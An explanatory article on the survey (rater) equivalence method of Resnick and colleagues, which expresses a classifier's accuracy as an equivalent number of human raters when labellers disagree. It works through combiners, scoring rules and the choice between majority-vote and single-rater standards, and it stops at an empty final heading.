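# Survey equivalence: Paul Resnick and colleagues on measuring classifiers against human labels

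## Why is a classifier's accuracy hard to interpret when people disagree?

Survey equivalence measures how well an automated classifier performs, expressed as a number of people. It applies to tasks where human judgment is the only available standard and people disagree, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic or whether a news article contains misinformation. Resnick, Kong and colleagues introduced it in *Survey Equivalence* (2021) because the usual scores conflate how good the classifier is with how much the human raters agree with one another.

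Paul Resnick and Grant Schoenebeck work at the University of Michigan School of Information, Yuqing Kong at Peking University and Tim Weninger at the University of Notre Dame. Resnick helped create GroupLens, an early recommender system (software that suggests items to one person based on other people's ratings), and later worked on content moderation (deciding what a platform should remove or make less prominent). One project he lists on his website estimates what percentage of comments about top news stories people would label hateful, offensive or toxic. Because those labels are human judgments, anyone who automates the labelling needs to know how well the software substitutes for people.

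The paper has had three titles. It came out in June 2021 as *Survey Equivalence: A Procedure for Measuring Classifier Accuracy Against Human Labels*. In a November 2025 revision, Resnick and his colleagues changed the measure's name from survey equivalence to rater equivalence and retitled the paper *Rater Equivalence*. The current version, *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, was online by 22 April 2026. It keeps the newer name for the measure and gives more space to how to score a classifier.

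### Labels, ground truth and agreement

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. For example, it might label a news article "yes" or "no" in answer to the question "Does this contain misinformation?" To find out how good the classifier is, an evaluator compares its labels with the ground truth, which is the correct label for each item. In some fields, the ground truth eventually becomes known. A biopsy shows whether the shadow on a scan was a tumour, and a forecast can be checked against what happened. No such test exists for misinformation, so the evaluator asks people, called raters, to label the articles, preferably several raters for each article, and uses their answers as the standard.

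A hard classifier assigns one label to each article, while a soft classifier gives a probability for each label, say 70% for "yes". In the model that Resnick and colleagues use, this figure is the chance that a randomly chosen rater would answer "yes". But its meaning depends on the training labels, as Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) point out in *Ex Machina*, where they trained classifiers to spot personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. A classifier trained on the share of raters who saw an attack predicts that share, while one trained on majority votes predicts how likely it is that most raters would see an attack. These predictions can differ considerably. For example, if 70% of a large population would flag an article, a majority vote of that population is certain to flag it.

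The simplest score for a hard classifier is percent agreement, often called accuracy, which is the share of items on which the classifier's label matches the standard. A classifier that matches the raters on 90 of 100 articles scores 90%. When several raters have labelled each article, evaluators commonly use only the most frequent label as the standard. Google Research, in *Building better AI benchmarks*, calls neglecting human disagreement a common oversight. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe a similar habit in tests of language models that grade other models' output. Evaluators merge several human ratings into a single "gold label" per item and take high agreement with those labels as a sign that the model judges well. Guerdan and colleagues object that a gold label may not exist for many of the items.

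### Noise and differences of judgment

Raters can disagree about an article because of noise, such as when one of them is tired, skims the text, or clicks the wrong button. Even careful raters make more mistakes on articles that are harder to judge. Raters can also disagree because of what Resnick and colleagues call subjectivity, which means that they attend to different features of an item or interpret the labelling criteria differently. A rater who made a mistake would correct it on a closer look, but two raters with different ideas of what counts as misinformation could reread the article carefully, agree on every fact in it, and still give conflicting labels.

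Disagreement over misinformation labels plausibly comes from both factual errors and different interpretations of the term. A rater who does not look up a statistic in an article may be wrong about whether it is false. Raters can also disagree about whether an article with accurate figures and a slanted headline "contains misinformation" because they take the word to cover different things. Their political outlook may also affect their labels. In the current version of the paper, Resnick and colleagues mention liberal and conservative raters who judge the tone of political content by standards that are consistent within each camp but differ between them.

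Labels alone are not enough to tell whether raters disagree because some are mistaken or because the question is a matter of judgment. Resnick and colleagues describe each item by its response state, the share of the rater population that would give it each possible label. Suppose raters are asked whether an article is misleading, and 90% would say "yes" to one article and 60% to another. If the question has a correct answer, and it is "yes" for both, then the misinformation in the first article is easier to spot. If the question is a matter of judgment, the first article is more misleading because more people find it so. Resnick and colleagues make this point about posts that may break an online community's rules, but both interpretations are also possible for news articles, and collecting more "yes" and "no" labels would not show which is right.

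*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) traces the variation in labels to ambiguous items, divergent interpretations and plain mistakes, and observes that machine learning commonly treats all of it as noise. The Wikipedia data give some reason to be wary of that. Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten people label each of about 116,000 comments, and the raters split on most of them. They trained each of four classifier designs twice, once on the majority's label and once on the share of raters who saw an attack. Training on shares gave the better result all four times, even when the test was to predict the majority's label. So the size of a split contains information that a majority vote discards. The splits were not necessarily differences of judgment, though, since raters would also split on a comment that was hard to judge.

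### What a raw score leaves open

Resnick and colleagues imagine a company that wants to use a language model to find comments that break its rules. Trained raters label a set of comments, and the model matches their majority vote 80% of the time. But the raters sometimes disagree with each other, and without knowing how often, nobody can tell whether 80% is poor or about as good as the task allows.

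In an example from the 2021 paper, 95% of raters give the same label on easy items, while on hard items they split 60 to 40. A classifier agrees with the majority on 95% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, which makes it exactly as good as a single human rater at producing the most common label. Suppose someone is choosing a test set of news articles. If 90% of the articles are easy, the classifier scores 91.5%, but if 90% are hard, it scores 63.5%. The first score looks excellent and the second looks poor, even though the classifier is as good as one human rater in both cases.

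Accuracy is no easier to interpret when the standard is one randomly chosen rater instead of the majority. On the hard articles, a classifier that always gave the majority's answer would match a random rater only 60% of the time, because the other 40% of raters disagree with the majority. The highest accuracy any classifier could expect on these articles is therefore 60%.

Resnick and colleagues ask what happens if the raters' labels become noisier while the classifier stays the same. The classifier's outputs are as close to the truth as before, and the truth is now harder for any one person to make out, so the classifier should look better, but its score goes down. In a made-up example with two possible labels, the classifier finds an article's correct label 90% of the time, each rater finds it 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The classifier and a rater then agree on 86%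 of articles (0.90 × 0.95 where both are right, plus 0.10 × 0.05 where both are wrong), while two raters agree with each other on 90.5%. If each rater is right only 80% of the time, the classifier's agreement with a rater falls to 74%, and the raters' agreement with each other falls to 68%.

| How often each rater is right | Classifier agrees with a rater | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 90.5% |
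| 80% | 74% | 68% |

The classifier's percent agreement has dropped twelve points, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Yet it was worse than a second rater at predicting a rater's answer, and now it is better. Resnick and colleagues find that percent agreement shares this problem with precision, recall and the standard scores for soft classifiers, because all of them count any mismatch with a human label against the classifier, however often humans disagree with each other.

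An evaluator who measures the raters' error rate can correct for it only by assuming how much the classifier's mistakes overlap with the raters'. In the current version of the paper, Resnick and colleagues give an example in which human labels are right 90% of the time. A flawless classifier would score 90% against those labels. A classifier that is right only 80% of the time would get the same score if it repeated all the raters' errors and made an equal number of its own elsewhere. Even knowing the raters' exact error rate, an evaluator could not tell the two classifiers apart. The evaluator also can't safely assume that the errors are unrelated, because software may pick up on features of an article that people ignore.

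Social scientists who code texts by hand instead measure agreement among raters with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. If alpha is too low, they revise the raters' training materials and try again. Wulczyn and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.45 for their Wikipedia labels, in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour. This check keeps out the worst data, but some disagreement always remains, and an evaluator can't tell from alpha what score a good classifier should get on the data that pass.

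Researchers often make a classifier's score easier to interpret by reporting a simple baseline's score next to it. For example, the majority of raters saw a personal attack in 0.9% of a random sample of Wikipedia comments. A program that never flagged anything would therefore agree with the majority about 99% of the time, so a 99% score from a classifier is unimpressive. Resnick and colleagues proposed using people as the baseline, by comparing how well the classifier and groups of raters predict another rater's label. A classifier's survey equivalence is the smallest number of raters whose combined labels score as well as the classifier does.

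### Forerunners

The idea of measuring a prediction's accuracy as a number of people, or of observations of people, predates its use on classifiers. In experimental economics, Ido Erev, Alvin Roth, Robert Slonim and colleagues (2007) wanted to grade theories that predict how people will play a game that no subject has yet played. Since no such theory fits actual play perfectly, they calculated how many observations of real players it would take to predict the average behaviour of the full sample as accurately as the theory does. They called this the "equivalent number of observations". According to Resnick and colleagues, this method treats two predictions as equally accurate when they receive equal coefficients in a linear regression. That ties it to one notion of accuracy. A platform that screens for misinformation may consider missed articles far worse than false alarms, and would want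 a score that reflects this.

Rothschild and Wolfers (2011), in *Forecasting Elections*, applied similar reasoning to polls. They used surveys that asked Americans both whom they would vote for and which presidential candidate they thought would win their state. Across 345 state races, the majority answer about who would win was right 279 times, compared with 239 for the majority answer about voting intentions. To explain the gap, Rothschild and Wolfers treated each respondent's expectation as the result of a private poll of *m* people, including the respondent. If *m* were in the thousands, nearly everyone would expect the same winner even in a close race, whereas if it were two or three, answers would vary by chance. They could therefore estimate *m* from how much respondents disagreed at a given margin of victory, and they arrived at 11, the respondent and ten friends. They concede that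 nobody's friends are a random sample, and that the figure describes how much information an answer contains, not whom the respondent talked to. Their purpose, though, was to measure the value of a survey question, and they could check the answers against real election results, which an evaluator with only conflicting labels cannot do.

The closest forerunner of survey equivalence is the human baseline that Wulczyn and colleagues built for their Wikipedia classifier. They randomly divided the labels for each comment between a "truth-group" of ten raters and a "prediction-group" of one to ten raters. They then compared both the classifier and the pooled labels of the prediction-group with the labels of the truth-group, and the classifier did better than a group of three. Because the truth-group used half of the labels, the researchers had to collect twenty per comment to test groups of up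 to ten. Resnick and colleagues cut the truth-group to a single rater, so twenty labels would be enough to test groups of up to nineteen. They also added a way to express results that fall between two group sizes, such as 4.77 raters, which an evaluator reads off a power curve, a graph of the expected score for each group size.

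## How is survey equivalence calculated?

Calculating survey equivalence requires a set of items, several human labels for each item, and the classifier's outputs. Resnick and colleagues explain the method with an invented task in which raters see a picture of a cat beside a picture of a dog and pick the one they prefer. Each pair of pictures is an item, and each rater's choice is a label, C for cat or D for dog. The classifier predicts which picture a rater will pick.

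### The procedure

The evaluator collects K labels for each item and puts them in a table with one row per item and K columns. A column can hold labels from different raters. Resnick and colleagues picture a pool of raters in which the next free rater labels the next item in a queue, and they ignore who gave which label. They treat the labels in a row as independent random draws from the item's response state, as if each rater drew a ball from an urn in which, say, 80% of the balls are marked C.

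The evaluator then scores the classifier against each of the K columns and averages the scores. In each comparison, one person per item is the evaluation rater, whose label serves as the standard. Resnick and colleagues prefer this to a majority vote because it gives the classifier credit in proportion to how many people agree with it.

Next, the evaluator measures how well groups of people do the same task. To test groups of three, the evaluator picks three columns at random and treats the three labels in each row as the work of a benchmark panel, a simulated group of raters. A combiner, a rule for turning several labels into one prediction, then predicts what another rater would answer. The evaluator scores these predictions against each of the unused columns, averages the results, and repeats this with other sets of three. The researchers' software library, surveyequivalence, uses at most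 200 sets for each panel size by default, according to its reference guide, *API*. With ten labels per item, there are 120 ways to choose three columns, so the program uses them all. There are 252 ways to choose five, so it takes a random sample of 200.

The evaluator does this for every panel size from zero to K − 1. A panel of zero raters has no labels, so the combiner gives the same default prediction for every item. The power curve plots the average score against the panel size.

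The classifier's score is a horizontal line on the same graph, and its survey equivalence is the panel size at which the line first meets the curve. Let h be the classifier's score, cₖ the average score of panels of k raters, and k the smallest panel size that beats the classifier. Then:

survey equivalence = (k − 1) + (h − cₖ₋₁) / (cₖ − cₖ₋₁)

The fraction measures how far the classifier's score lies along the line from one panel size's score to the next. Resnick and colleagues interpret a value of 1.96 as a panel with two raters for 96% of the items and one rater for the rest. A value below 1 means that some items have one rater, and the rest have none and get the default prediction. If the classifier does worse than a panel of zero raters, the evaluator reports its equivalence as "less than 0". If it does better than the largest panel, the evaluator can report only a lower bound.

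### Cross-entropy and information gain

The procedure works with any score, including percent agreement, but Resnick and colleagues favour cross-entropy, which applies to soft classifiers. For each item, the evaluator looks up the probability that the classifier gave to the label the rater chose, takes its logarithm to base 2, and averages the results:

cross-entropy score = (1/n) × Σ log₂ pᵢ

Here n is the number of items, and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gave to the rater's label on item i. A probability of 100% earns 0, 50% earns −1 and 25% earns −2, so scores closer to zero are better. (The current version of the paper puts a minus sign in front of the formula, which makes lower scores better but leaves the gaps between them the same size.)

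In a small version of the cat and dog example, a rater labels eight pairs C and two pairs D. The classifier gives C a 77% chance on seven of the C pairs and 32% on the eighth. It gives D a 68% chance on both D pairs. Its score is (7 × log₂ 0.77 + log₂ 0.32 + 2 × log₂ 0.68) / 10, or −0.54.

To interpret that number, the evaluator compares it with the score for always predicting the base rate, the overall frequency of each label. In this example the base rate of C is 63%, and always predicting 63% scores −0.82. The classifier's information gain is the difference between the two scores, 0.28 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In surveyequivalence's *Tutorials*, the researchers subtract the base-rate score from every point on the power curve, so the curve starts at zero and its height shows how much information a panel's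 labels give about the next rater's label.

### Three ways to combine labels

The majority vote combiner outputs the label most of the panel chose and breaks ties at random. The evaluator has to pair this combiner with a score for hard classifiers, such as percent agreement.

The frequency combiner uses each label's share of the panel as its probability, so two Cs and a D become a 67% chance of C. If the whole panel chose C, D gets a probability of 0%, and one evaluation rater who chose D would make the score minus infinity, because the score uses the logarithm of that probability. The software therefore replaces 100% with 98% and 0% with 2%.

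Both of these rules use only the labels for the item in question. The Anonymous Bayesian Combiner also learns from the rest of the dataset. Suppose that on other items, after two Cs and a D, the next label was C 90% of the time. When a panel's labels are two Cs and a D, the combiner then gives C a 90% chance. It is anonymous because it ignores who the raters are, and Bayesian because it starts from the base rate and updates it using the panel's labels.

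Suppose a panel's labels are D, C, D, C, C. The combiner first estimates how common this sequence is. For each item, Resnick and colleagues calculate the chance of getting the sequence by drawing five of the item's labels at random. They don't count the items whose first five labels match the sequence exactly, because the order of the columns is arbitrary and such a count would leave most of the data unused.

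For an item with nine labels, two D and seven C, there are 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 15,120 ways to draw five labels in order. The two Ds can fill the first and third places in 2 × 1 = 2 ways, and the Cs can fill the other three in 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ways. So 2 × 210 = 420 of the 15,120 draws produce the sequence DCDCC, a probability of 1/36.

The combiner averages this probability over all the items except the one it is making a prediction for, so that an item's own labels can't influence its prediction. It then does the same for the longer sequence D, C, D, C, C, C. Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next label is C:

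chance of C next = average probability of D, C, D, C, C, C / average probability of D, C, D, C, C

For example, suppose the dataset contains only two other items, the one above and one with four D and five C labels. In the first item, drawing two Ds and three Cs leaves only Cs, so all 420 draws are followed by a C. In the second, 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 720 of the 15,120 draws produce the five-label sequence. Two Ds and two Cs are then left, so the next label is a C half the time, which counts as 360 draws. The prediction is (420 + 360) / (420 + 720), or about 68%. The frequency combiner would give 60%, because three of the panel's five labels were C.

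### The cat and dog example

Resnick and colleagues use an example with three response states. A rater has an 80% chance of choosing C for 70% of the items, a 50% chance for another 10%, and a 10% chance for the remaining 20%. The base rate of C is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 63%. One can calculate the survey equivalence from these figures by arithmetic, without simulating any raters.

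Always predicting 63% scores −0.951 in the long run. Suppose a panel has one rater, who chooses C. The chance that two raters both choose C is 0.7 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 47.5%. Dividing this by 63% gives a 75.4% chance that a second rater chooses C if the first one did. The other predictions are calculated the same way, and the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner would arrive at them with unlimited data.

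| Panel's labels | How often this happens | Chance that the next label is C |
|---|---|---|
| C | 63% | 75.4% |
| D | 37% | 41.9% |
| C and C | 47.5% | 78.1% |
| One of each | 31% | 67.0% |
| D and D | 21.5% | 23.8% |

Panels of one rater score −0.870 on average, an information gain of about 0.081 bits over the base rate. Panels of two score −0.814, a gain of about 0.137 bits.

The invented classifier is a hard one. It outputs C for 90% of the items in the first group, 50% in the second and 5% in the third, which makes it somewhat better than one person at giving the most popular answer. To score it with cross-entropy, the evaluator has to turn its labels into probabilities. It outputs C on 69% of all items, and raters choose C 76.8% of the time on those items and 32.3% of the time on the rest. Replacing its labels with those two probabilities gives an information gain of about 0.130 bits.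 That is more than one rater gains and less than two gain, so the formula gives:

1 + (0.130 − 0.081) / (0.137 − 0.081) ≈ 1.88

When Resnick and colleagues simulated 1,000 items with ten labels each from the same model, they got a survey equivalence of 1.96, with a 95% range of 1.63 to 2.54. The classifier matches a random rater on 74% of items, while two raters match each other on 69%.

The probabilities of 76.8% and 32.3% are calibrated, meaning they match how often raters choose C. Calibration matters because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the classifier had reported 98% whenever it favoured C and 2% whenever it favoured D, its outputs would contain the same information, but its score would be about −1.49, far worse than always predicting the base rate. Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating a soft classifier before scoring it. In their tutorials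 for surveyequivalence, they use isotonic regression, which adjusts the classifier's probabilities to fit the observed frequencies without reversing their order.

### Why a poor combiner flatters the classifier

A panel's predictions can be overconfident too. After a single C, the frequency combiner gives C a 98% chance, although the true chance in the example is 75.4%. One-rater panels then score about −1.77, so by this measure asking one person is much worse than predicting the base rate without asking anyone. Larger panels produce less extreme predictions, but it takes several raters to offset the loss. On the simulated data, the frequency combiner raised the classifier's survey equivalence from 1.96 to 6.32. The classifier and the raters' labels were unchanged, but the panels made worse predictions from those labels, so it took more raters to match the classifier.

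The Anonymous Bayesian Combiner avoids this problem if there are enough items. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. For a panel, the true probability of C is the chance that the next rater chooses C, given the panel's labels. Resnick and colleagues prove that the combiner's predictions converge on this probability as the number of items grows. In the limit, no other way of combining the same anonymous labels has a higher expected score, whatever the panel size. The power curve is then as high as possible, so it reaches the classifier's score at the smallest possible panel size. Resnick and colleagues proved this for cross-entropy in the 2021 paper and extend it to every proper scoring rule in the current version. The result does not cover combiners that use the raters' identities. If some raters were much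 more careful than others, a combiner that gave their labels more weight might score higher.

Resnick and colleagues also prove that, as the number of items grows, a panel's information gain under this combiner approaches the mutual information between its labels and the next rater's label. Mutual information is the standard measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A calibrated classifier's information gain likewise approaches the mutual information between its output and the next rater's label. They use these results to justify saying that the classifier in the example provides as much information as 1.96 raters.

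Majority vote with percent agreement gave 4.31 on the same data, with a 95% range of 2.88 to 4.81. This pairing ignores the size of the majority, so it doesn't measure information. The figure is also unstable because a majority vote improves only at odd panel sizes. A fourth rater can at most create a tie, which the combiner breaks at random. Under the model, a majority of three should match another rater 74.2% of the time, barely more than the classifier's 74.0%, and the equivalence should be about 2.96. In the simulated data, the classifier scored slightly higher than the panels of three. Because panels of four do no better, that small difference pushed the result past 4.

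### Statistical limits

One label per item has to be kept as the standard, so ten labels per item allow panels of at most nine raters. Resnick and colleagues tried to get around this limit by estimating the distribution of response states from the data and generating as many artificial labels as they liked. This worked poorly. Even when they had created the data and knew the type of distribution it came from, their estimates could be wrong enough to distort the power curve substantially.

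The researchers use bootstrapping to measure the uncertainty in a result. They draw a new set of items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculate the survey equivalence, and do this hundreds of times. The 95% range covers the middle 95% of the results. They resample items rather than raters because most datasets have too few raters per item for resampling raters to make sense. This takes a lot of computing, and they report in their tutorials for surveyequivalence that an analysis of 2,000 Wikipedia comments with 500 resamples took about 12 hours on a server with 20 processor cores.

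These ranges can be wide even when the classifier's score is precise, because each additional rater usually adds less than the one before. In the cat and dog example, the second rater adds 0.056 bits, while the third to ninth add about 0.012 bits each on average, based on the 0.223 bits that panels of nine gained in the simulation. An error of 0.01 bits in the classifier's score would therefore move its equivalence by about 0.2 raters if the true value were between one and two, but by most of a rater if it were higher. The curve has little room to rise after nine raters, because even perfect knowledge of every item's response state would gain only 0.252 bits.

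The flattening also makes estimates from small datasets too high on average. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose true equivalence is 5, on a curve that rises steeply from three raters to five and slowly from five to seven. A small chance error in the classifier's favour can raise the estimate to 7, but only a much larger error against it would lower the estimate to 3. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of items grows, provided that the power curve keeps rising and the true value is within the range of panel sizes the data can simulate.

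## Should a classifier be scored against one person or a majority vote?

The usual argument for scoring against a majority vote is that voting cancels out some of the raters' mistakes. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided each member is right more often than not. Resnick and colleagues accept this, but warn that evaluators rarely have many raters and that a vote of a few is not a safe substitute for the truth. In the current version of the paper, they add the more basic objection that voting also discards genuine differences of opinion.

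### Objectivity and equanimity

Resnick and colleagues now choose the standard based on two properties of the task. A task has objectivity if each item has one correct label, regardless of what people think. It has equanimity if every error is equally bad, no matter how easy the item is to label. Looking for tumours on scans plausibly has both, because the tumour is either there or not, and missing it harms the patient just as much even if most radiologists would have missed it.

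For a task with both properties, Resnick and colleagues use the objective utility model, in which a classifier's value depends only on matching the correct labels. If there are no correct labels, they use the subjective utility model, in which a classifier's value is its average agreement with individual people. For example, removing a post pleases some users and angers others, and this model weights each person's reaction equally.

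Some tasks have correct labels but lack equanimity, because some errors matter more than others. For example, users may forgive a platform for missing a subtle falsehood but be furious if it misses a blatant one. Resnick and colleagues call the subjective model a pragmatic choice for such tasks, since it penalizes an error more when more people would notice it. Suppose the score is percent agreement with one randomly chosen rater. If raters split 95 to 5 on an article, choosing the less popular label lowers the expected score on that article from 0.95 to 0.05. If they split 55 to 45, it lowers the score by only 0.10. Against the majority vote of a very large panel, both errors would lower the score by the same amount.

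This choice works badly if the dangerous errors are subtle. If only 30% of raters recognise a well-disguised false medical claim, a classifier that misses it agrees with the other 70% and scores higher than one that catches it. Using a majority vote doesn't help, because most raters miss the claim.

An evaluator may also find it hard to tell whether a task is objective. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that annotators disagree even on tasks that seem objective, and attributes this disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context.

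### How a majority vote can mislead

Under the subjective utility model, a classifier's value equals its expected score against one randomly chosen rater. Suppose 60% of people would label each item positive, and a classifier always answers "positive". Its expected score is 60% against a random rater, 64.8% against the majority vote of three raters, and 68.3% against the majority vote of five. The score approaches 100% as the panel grows. These panel scores overstate the classifier's value because the 40% who disagree with it are usually outvoted.

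Scoring against a majority vote can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, 90% of raters would label 35% of the items positive, and 30% of raters would label the rest positive. One classifier always answers "positive" and another always answers "negative". The first agrees with a single rater slightly more often, since 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.51. But the majority vote of three raters is positive 97.2% of the time on the first group of items and only 21.6% of the time on the second. Against that vote, "always positive" scores 0.35 × 0.972 + 0.65 × 0.216 = 0.481, so "always negative" ranks higher, and larger panels widen the gap.

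| Standard | "Always positive" | "Always negative" |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.510 | 0.490 |
| Majority of three | 0.481 | 0.519 |
| Majority of five | 0.453 | 0.547 |
| Majority of a very large panel | 0.350 | 0.650 |

The "always negative" classifier matches the majority label on more items, but by smaller margins, much as a party can win most districts with fewer votes overall. Scoring against a majority vote ignores those margins. Resnick and colleagues observe that it mainly rewards a classifier for distinguishing items that 51% of people would label positive from items that 49% would, while scoring against one rater mainly rewards it for distinguishing the 51% items from items that 98% would.

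The survey equivalence procedure scores the classifier against each rater separately and averages the scores. This average has the same expected value as a score against one rater but varies less by chance.

### What if an institution wants the majority's view?

Resnick and colleagues' argument for scoring against a single rater depends almost entirely on how they define a classifier's value. They define it as the average score against individual people, which is also the expected score against a randomly chosen person, so their proof takes only a few lines. Anyone who rejects the result would have to dispute the definition.

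An institution could reasonably want a classifier that matches the majority instead. Suppose an online forum removes whatever most of its members find offensive. A classifier's value to the forum is then how often it agrees with the majority of members. In the example above, "always negative" agrees with the majority on 65% of items and "always positive" on 35%, so single-rater scoring would favour the wrong classifier. Small panels only roughly represent the whole membership, but scoring against their majority votes ranks these two classifiers correctly.

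Or suppose three moderators vote on every post, and the forum wants software that reproduces their decisions. The outcome to predict is the vote of three people, so scoring against panels of three is unbiased for the same reason that scoring against one rater is unbiased in the subjective model. The counterexamples show that an evaluator can't use majority votes to estimate how many people a classifier will satisfy, but they don't show that satisfying the most people is always the right goal.

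### When there is a correct label

Resnick and colleagues found no panel size that works reliably under the objective utility model. In one of their examples, half the items are positive, and raters mislabel 20% of the positive items and 30% of the negative ones. A classifier that is right on 99% of items agrees with a single rater only 74% of the time, and with the majority of five raters 88% of the time. In their least noisy example, where raters agree with each other far more often, the same classifier still agrees with one rater 94% of the time.

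Larger panels bring the score closer to the truth in this example, as Condorcet's result suggests. But an evaluator without correct labels cannot tell how much of the gap remains. Resnick and colleagues conclude that a company has no principled basis for a rule such as "deploy the classifier if it scores at least 80%".

Larger panels also don't always rank classifiers better. Resnick and colleagues construct a case with three kinds of item, where the correct label is always the one most people would choose.

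| Share of items | Raters who choose the correct label | First classifier is right | Second classifier is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| 40% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 40% | 54% | 80% | 50% |

The first classifier is right on 74% of all items and the second on 64%. Scoring against one rater ranks them correctly, 0.6152 to 0.6144, but scoring against a majority of three reverses the order, 0.6314 to 0.6331. This happens because a majority of three is much more accurate than one rater on the middle group, where the second classifier is better, but barely more accurate on the last group, where the first is better. By the same calculation, a majority of five still gives the wrong order and a majority of seven gives the right one.

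This is weak evidence in favour of single raters. The correct order depends on a difference of 0.0008, and with one label per item an evaluator would need more than a million items to distinguish that from chance. Resnick and colleagues also give a cross-entropy example, in which the reversal occurs only if one classifier's accuracy on positive items is between about 95.9% and 96.1%. If that accuracy is slightly higher, one rater and a panel of three both give the wrong order. When there are only two response states and the score is percent agreement, larger panels are better.

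Resnick and colleagues concede that the reversals are small. But they reply that a small difference can determine which classifier a company deploys, and that the company can't know whether its own data would produce a reversal. They advise evaluators to do all they can to get the true labels, even if only for a sample of items. They consider this feasible for most objective tasks, because the truth usually becomes known eventually. Evaluators who can't get true labels may still want to score against one rater, since that leaves more labels for benchmark panels, but they should treat the resulting survey equivalence as a rough guide.

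### The 2021 argument

The 2021 paper did not separate the two utility models. Resnick and colleagues recommended scoring against a single rater whether people disagreed because of taste or because some items were harder to judge. They argued that in both cases the score would measure how much a classifier reveals about an item's response state. This is a good reason if the evaluator wants to predict how people will respond, but it is less persuasive if the goal is to find out whether a scan shows a tumour, because the share of people who see one is only evidence of whether it is there.

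Resnick and colleagues identified one setting, which they called uniform noise, in which the number of evaluation raters makes no difference. Under uniform noise, all items with the same correct label are equally hard and have the same distribution of rater responses. For example, 88% of raters might choose C on every item whose correct label is C, and 35% might choose C on every item whose correct label is D.

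The result requires a particular score, based on a measure called determinant mutual information. With two labels, the evaluator finds the share of items in each of four groups, according to the classifier's label and the rater's label, and calculates:

score = |(both C × both D) − (classifier C, rater D × classifier D, rater C)|

Under uniform noise, replacing the correct labels with one rater's labels multiplies every score by the same number, here 0.88 − 0.35 = 0.53. A majority of three raters chooses C on 96.0% of the first kind of item and 28.2% of the second, so using the majority's labels multiplies every score by about 0.68. In both cases the benchmark panels' scores shrink in the same proportion as the classifier's, so the classifier's line still meets the power curve at the same panel size. With enough items, the survey equivalence is therefore the same whether the classifier is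 scored against one rater, a majority of several or the truth.

The condition fails when a dataset mixes easy and hard items, as most sets of news articles or comments probably do. The proof also does not cover percent agreement or cross-entropy. The current version has negative results for the objective model because it allows for other scores and for items of varying difficulty.

### Removing noise before scoring

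Scoring a classifier against a single rater has a weakness even when there are no correct labels, because raters sometimes click the wrong button and record a label that doesn't reflect their opinion. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that such slips can bias the score. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to remove them. Like Resnick and colleagues, it compares classifiers with individual people, but it first estimates each person's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they could label the same item repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers.

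The estimate uses cases in which someone labelled the same item twice. Let p be the chance that a label differs from the rater's primary label. With two possible labels, the rater's two answers conflict when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). On one group of contested comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 18%. The researchers then correct the observed split between labels:

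corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

A 60–40 split becomes about 65–35. If the minority's share is smaller than p, the method treats all the minority labels as slips and keeps only the majority's label. For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues predict each rater's answers from those of similar raters, as a recommender system would, and count the wrong predictions as slips.

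They tested an ideal classifier that always gives the majority's label, and so scores 100% against majority votes.

| Task | Agreement with individuals' raw labels | Agreement after removing estimated slips |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in images | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Resnick and colleagues scored classifiers of comment toxicity by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. The ideal classifier scored 0.697 against the raw labels and 0.734 after the correction for estimated labeling slips. Most of the disagreement over toxicity and adult content therefore remained after the correction.

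The credibility result is less certain because it comes from only 50 articles, and the researchers had no repeated labels for them. On adult content, where they could compare the two methods, they estimated a slip rate of 22.6% using predictions from similar raters, but only 5.4% using repeated labels. Relying on similar raters may therefore well have overcorrected the credibility scores. Gordon and colleagues also checked their procedure on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times. It closed 27.4% of the gap between the ideal classifier's accuracy and its accuracy against people's most frequent answers, so most of the error remained.

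Labeling slips matter less for survey equivalence than for a raw score. The evaluator scores the classifier and the benchmark panels against the same labels, so noise in those labels changes the result only if it affects how the two compare. Gordon and colleagues also give only the share of people who would agree with the classifier and don't convert it into a number of raters. Resnick and colleagues consider that share useful for deciding whether a task is too contentious to automate.

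Gordon and colleagues raise an objection to cross-entropy that also applies to survey equivalence. A platform must either remove a comment or leave it up. A soft classifier that correctly predicts a 60–40 split has made the best possible prediction, but either decision will displease at least 40% of people. An evaluator who cares mainly about those decisions can calculate survey equivalence with percent agreement, although the result measures agreement rather than information.

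Both methods assume that a person has one answer to each item. Gordon and colleagues point out that a fact-checker who labels the same article differently on two days may find either label acceptable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the retitled version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues deal with tasks in which many items have more than one "correct" rating. They emphasise that how evaluators ask for ratings affects the comparison between human and machine.

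### Whose labels count

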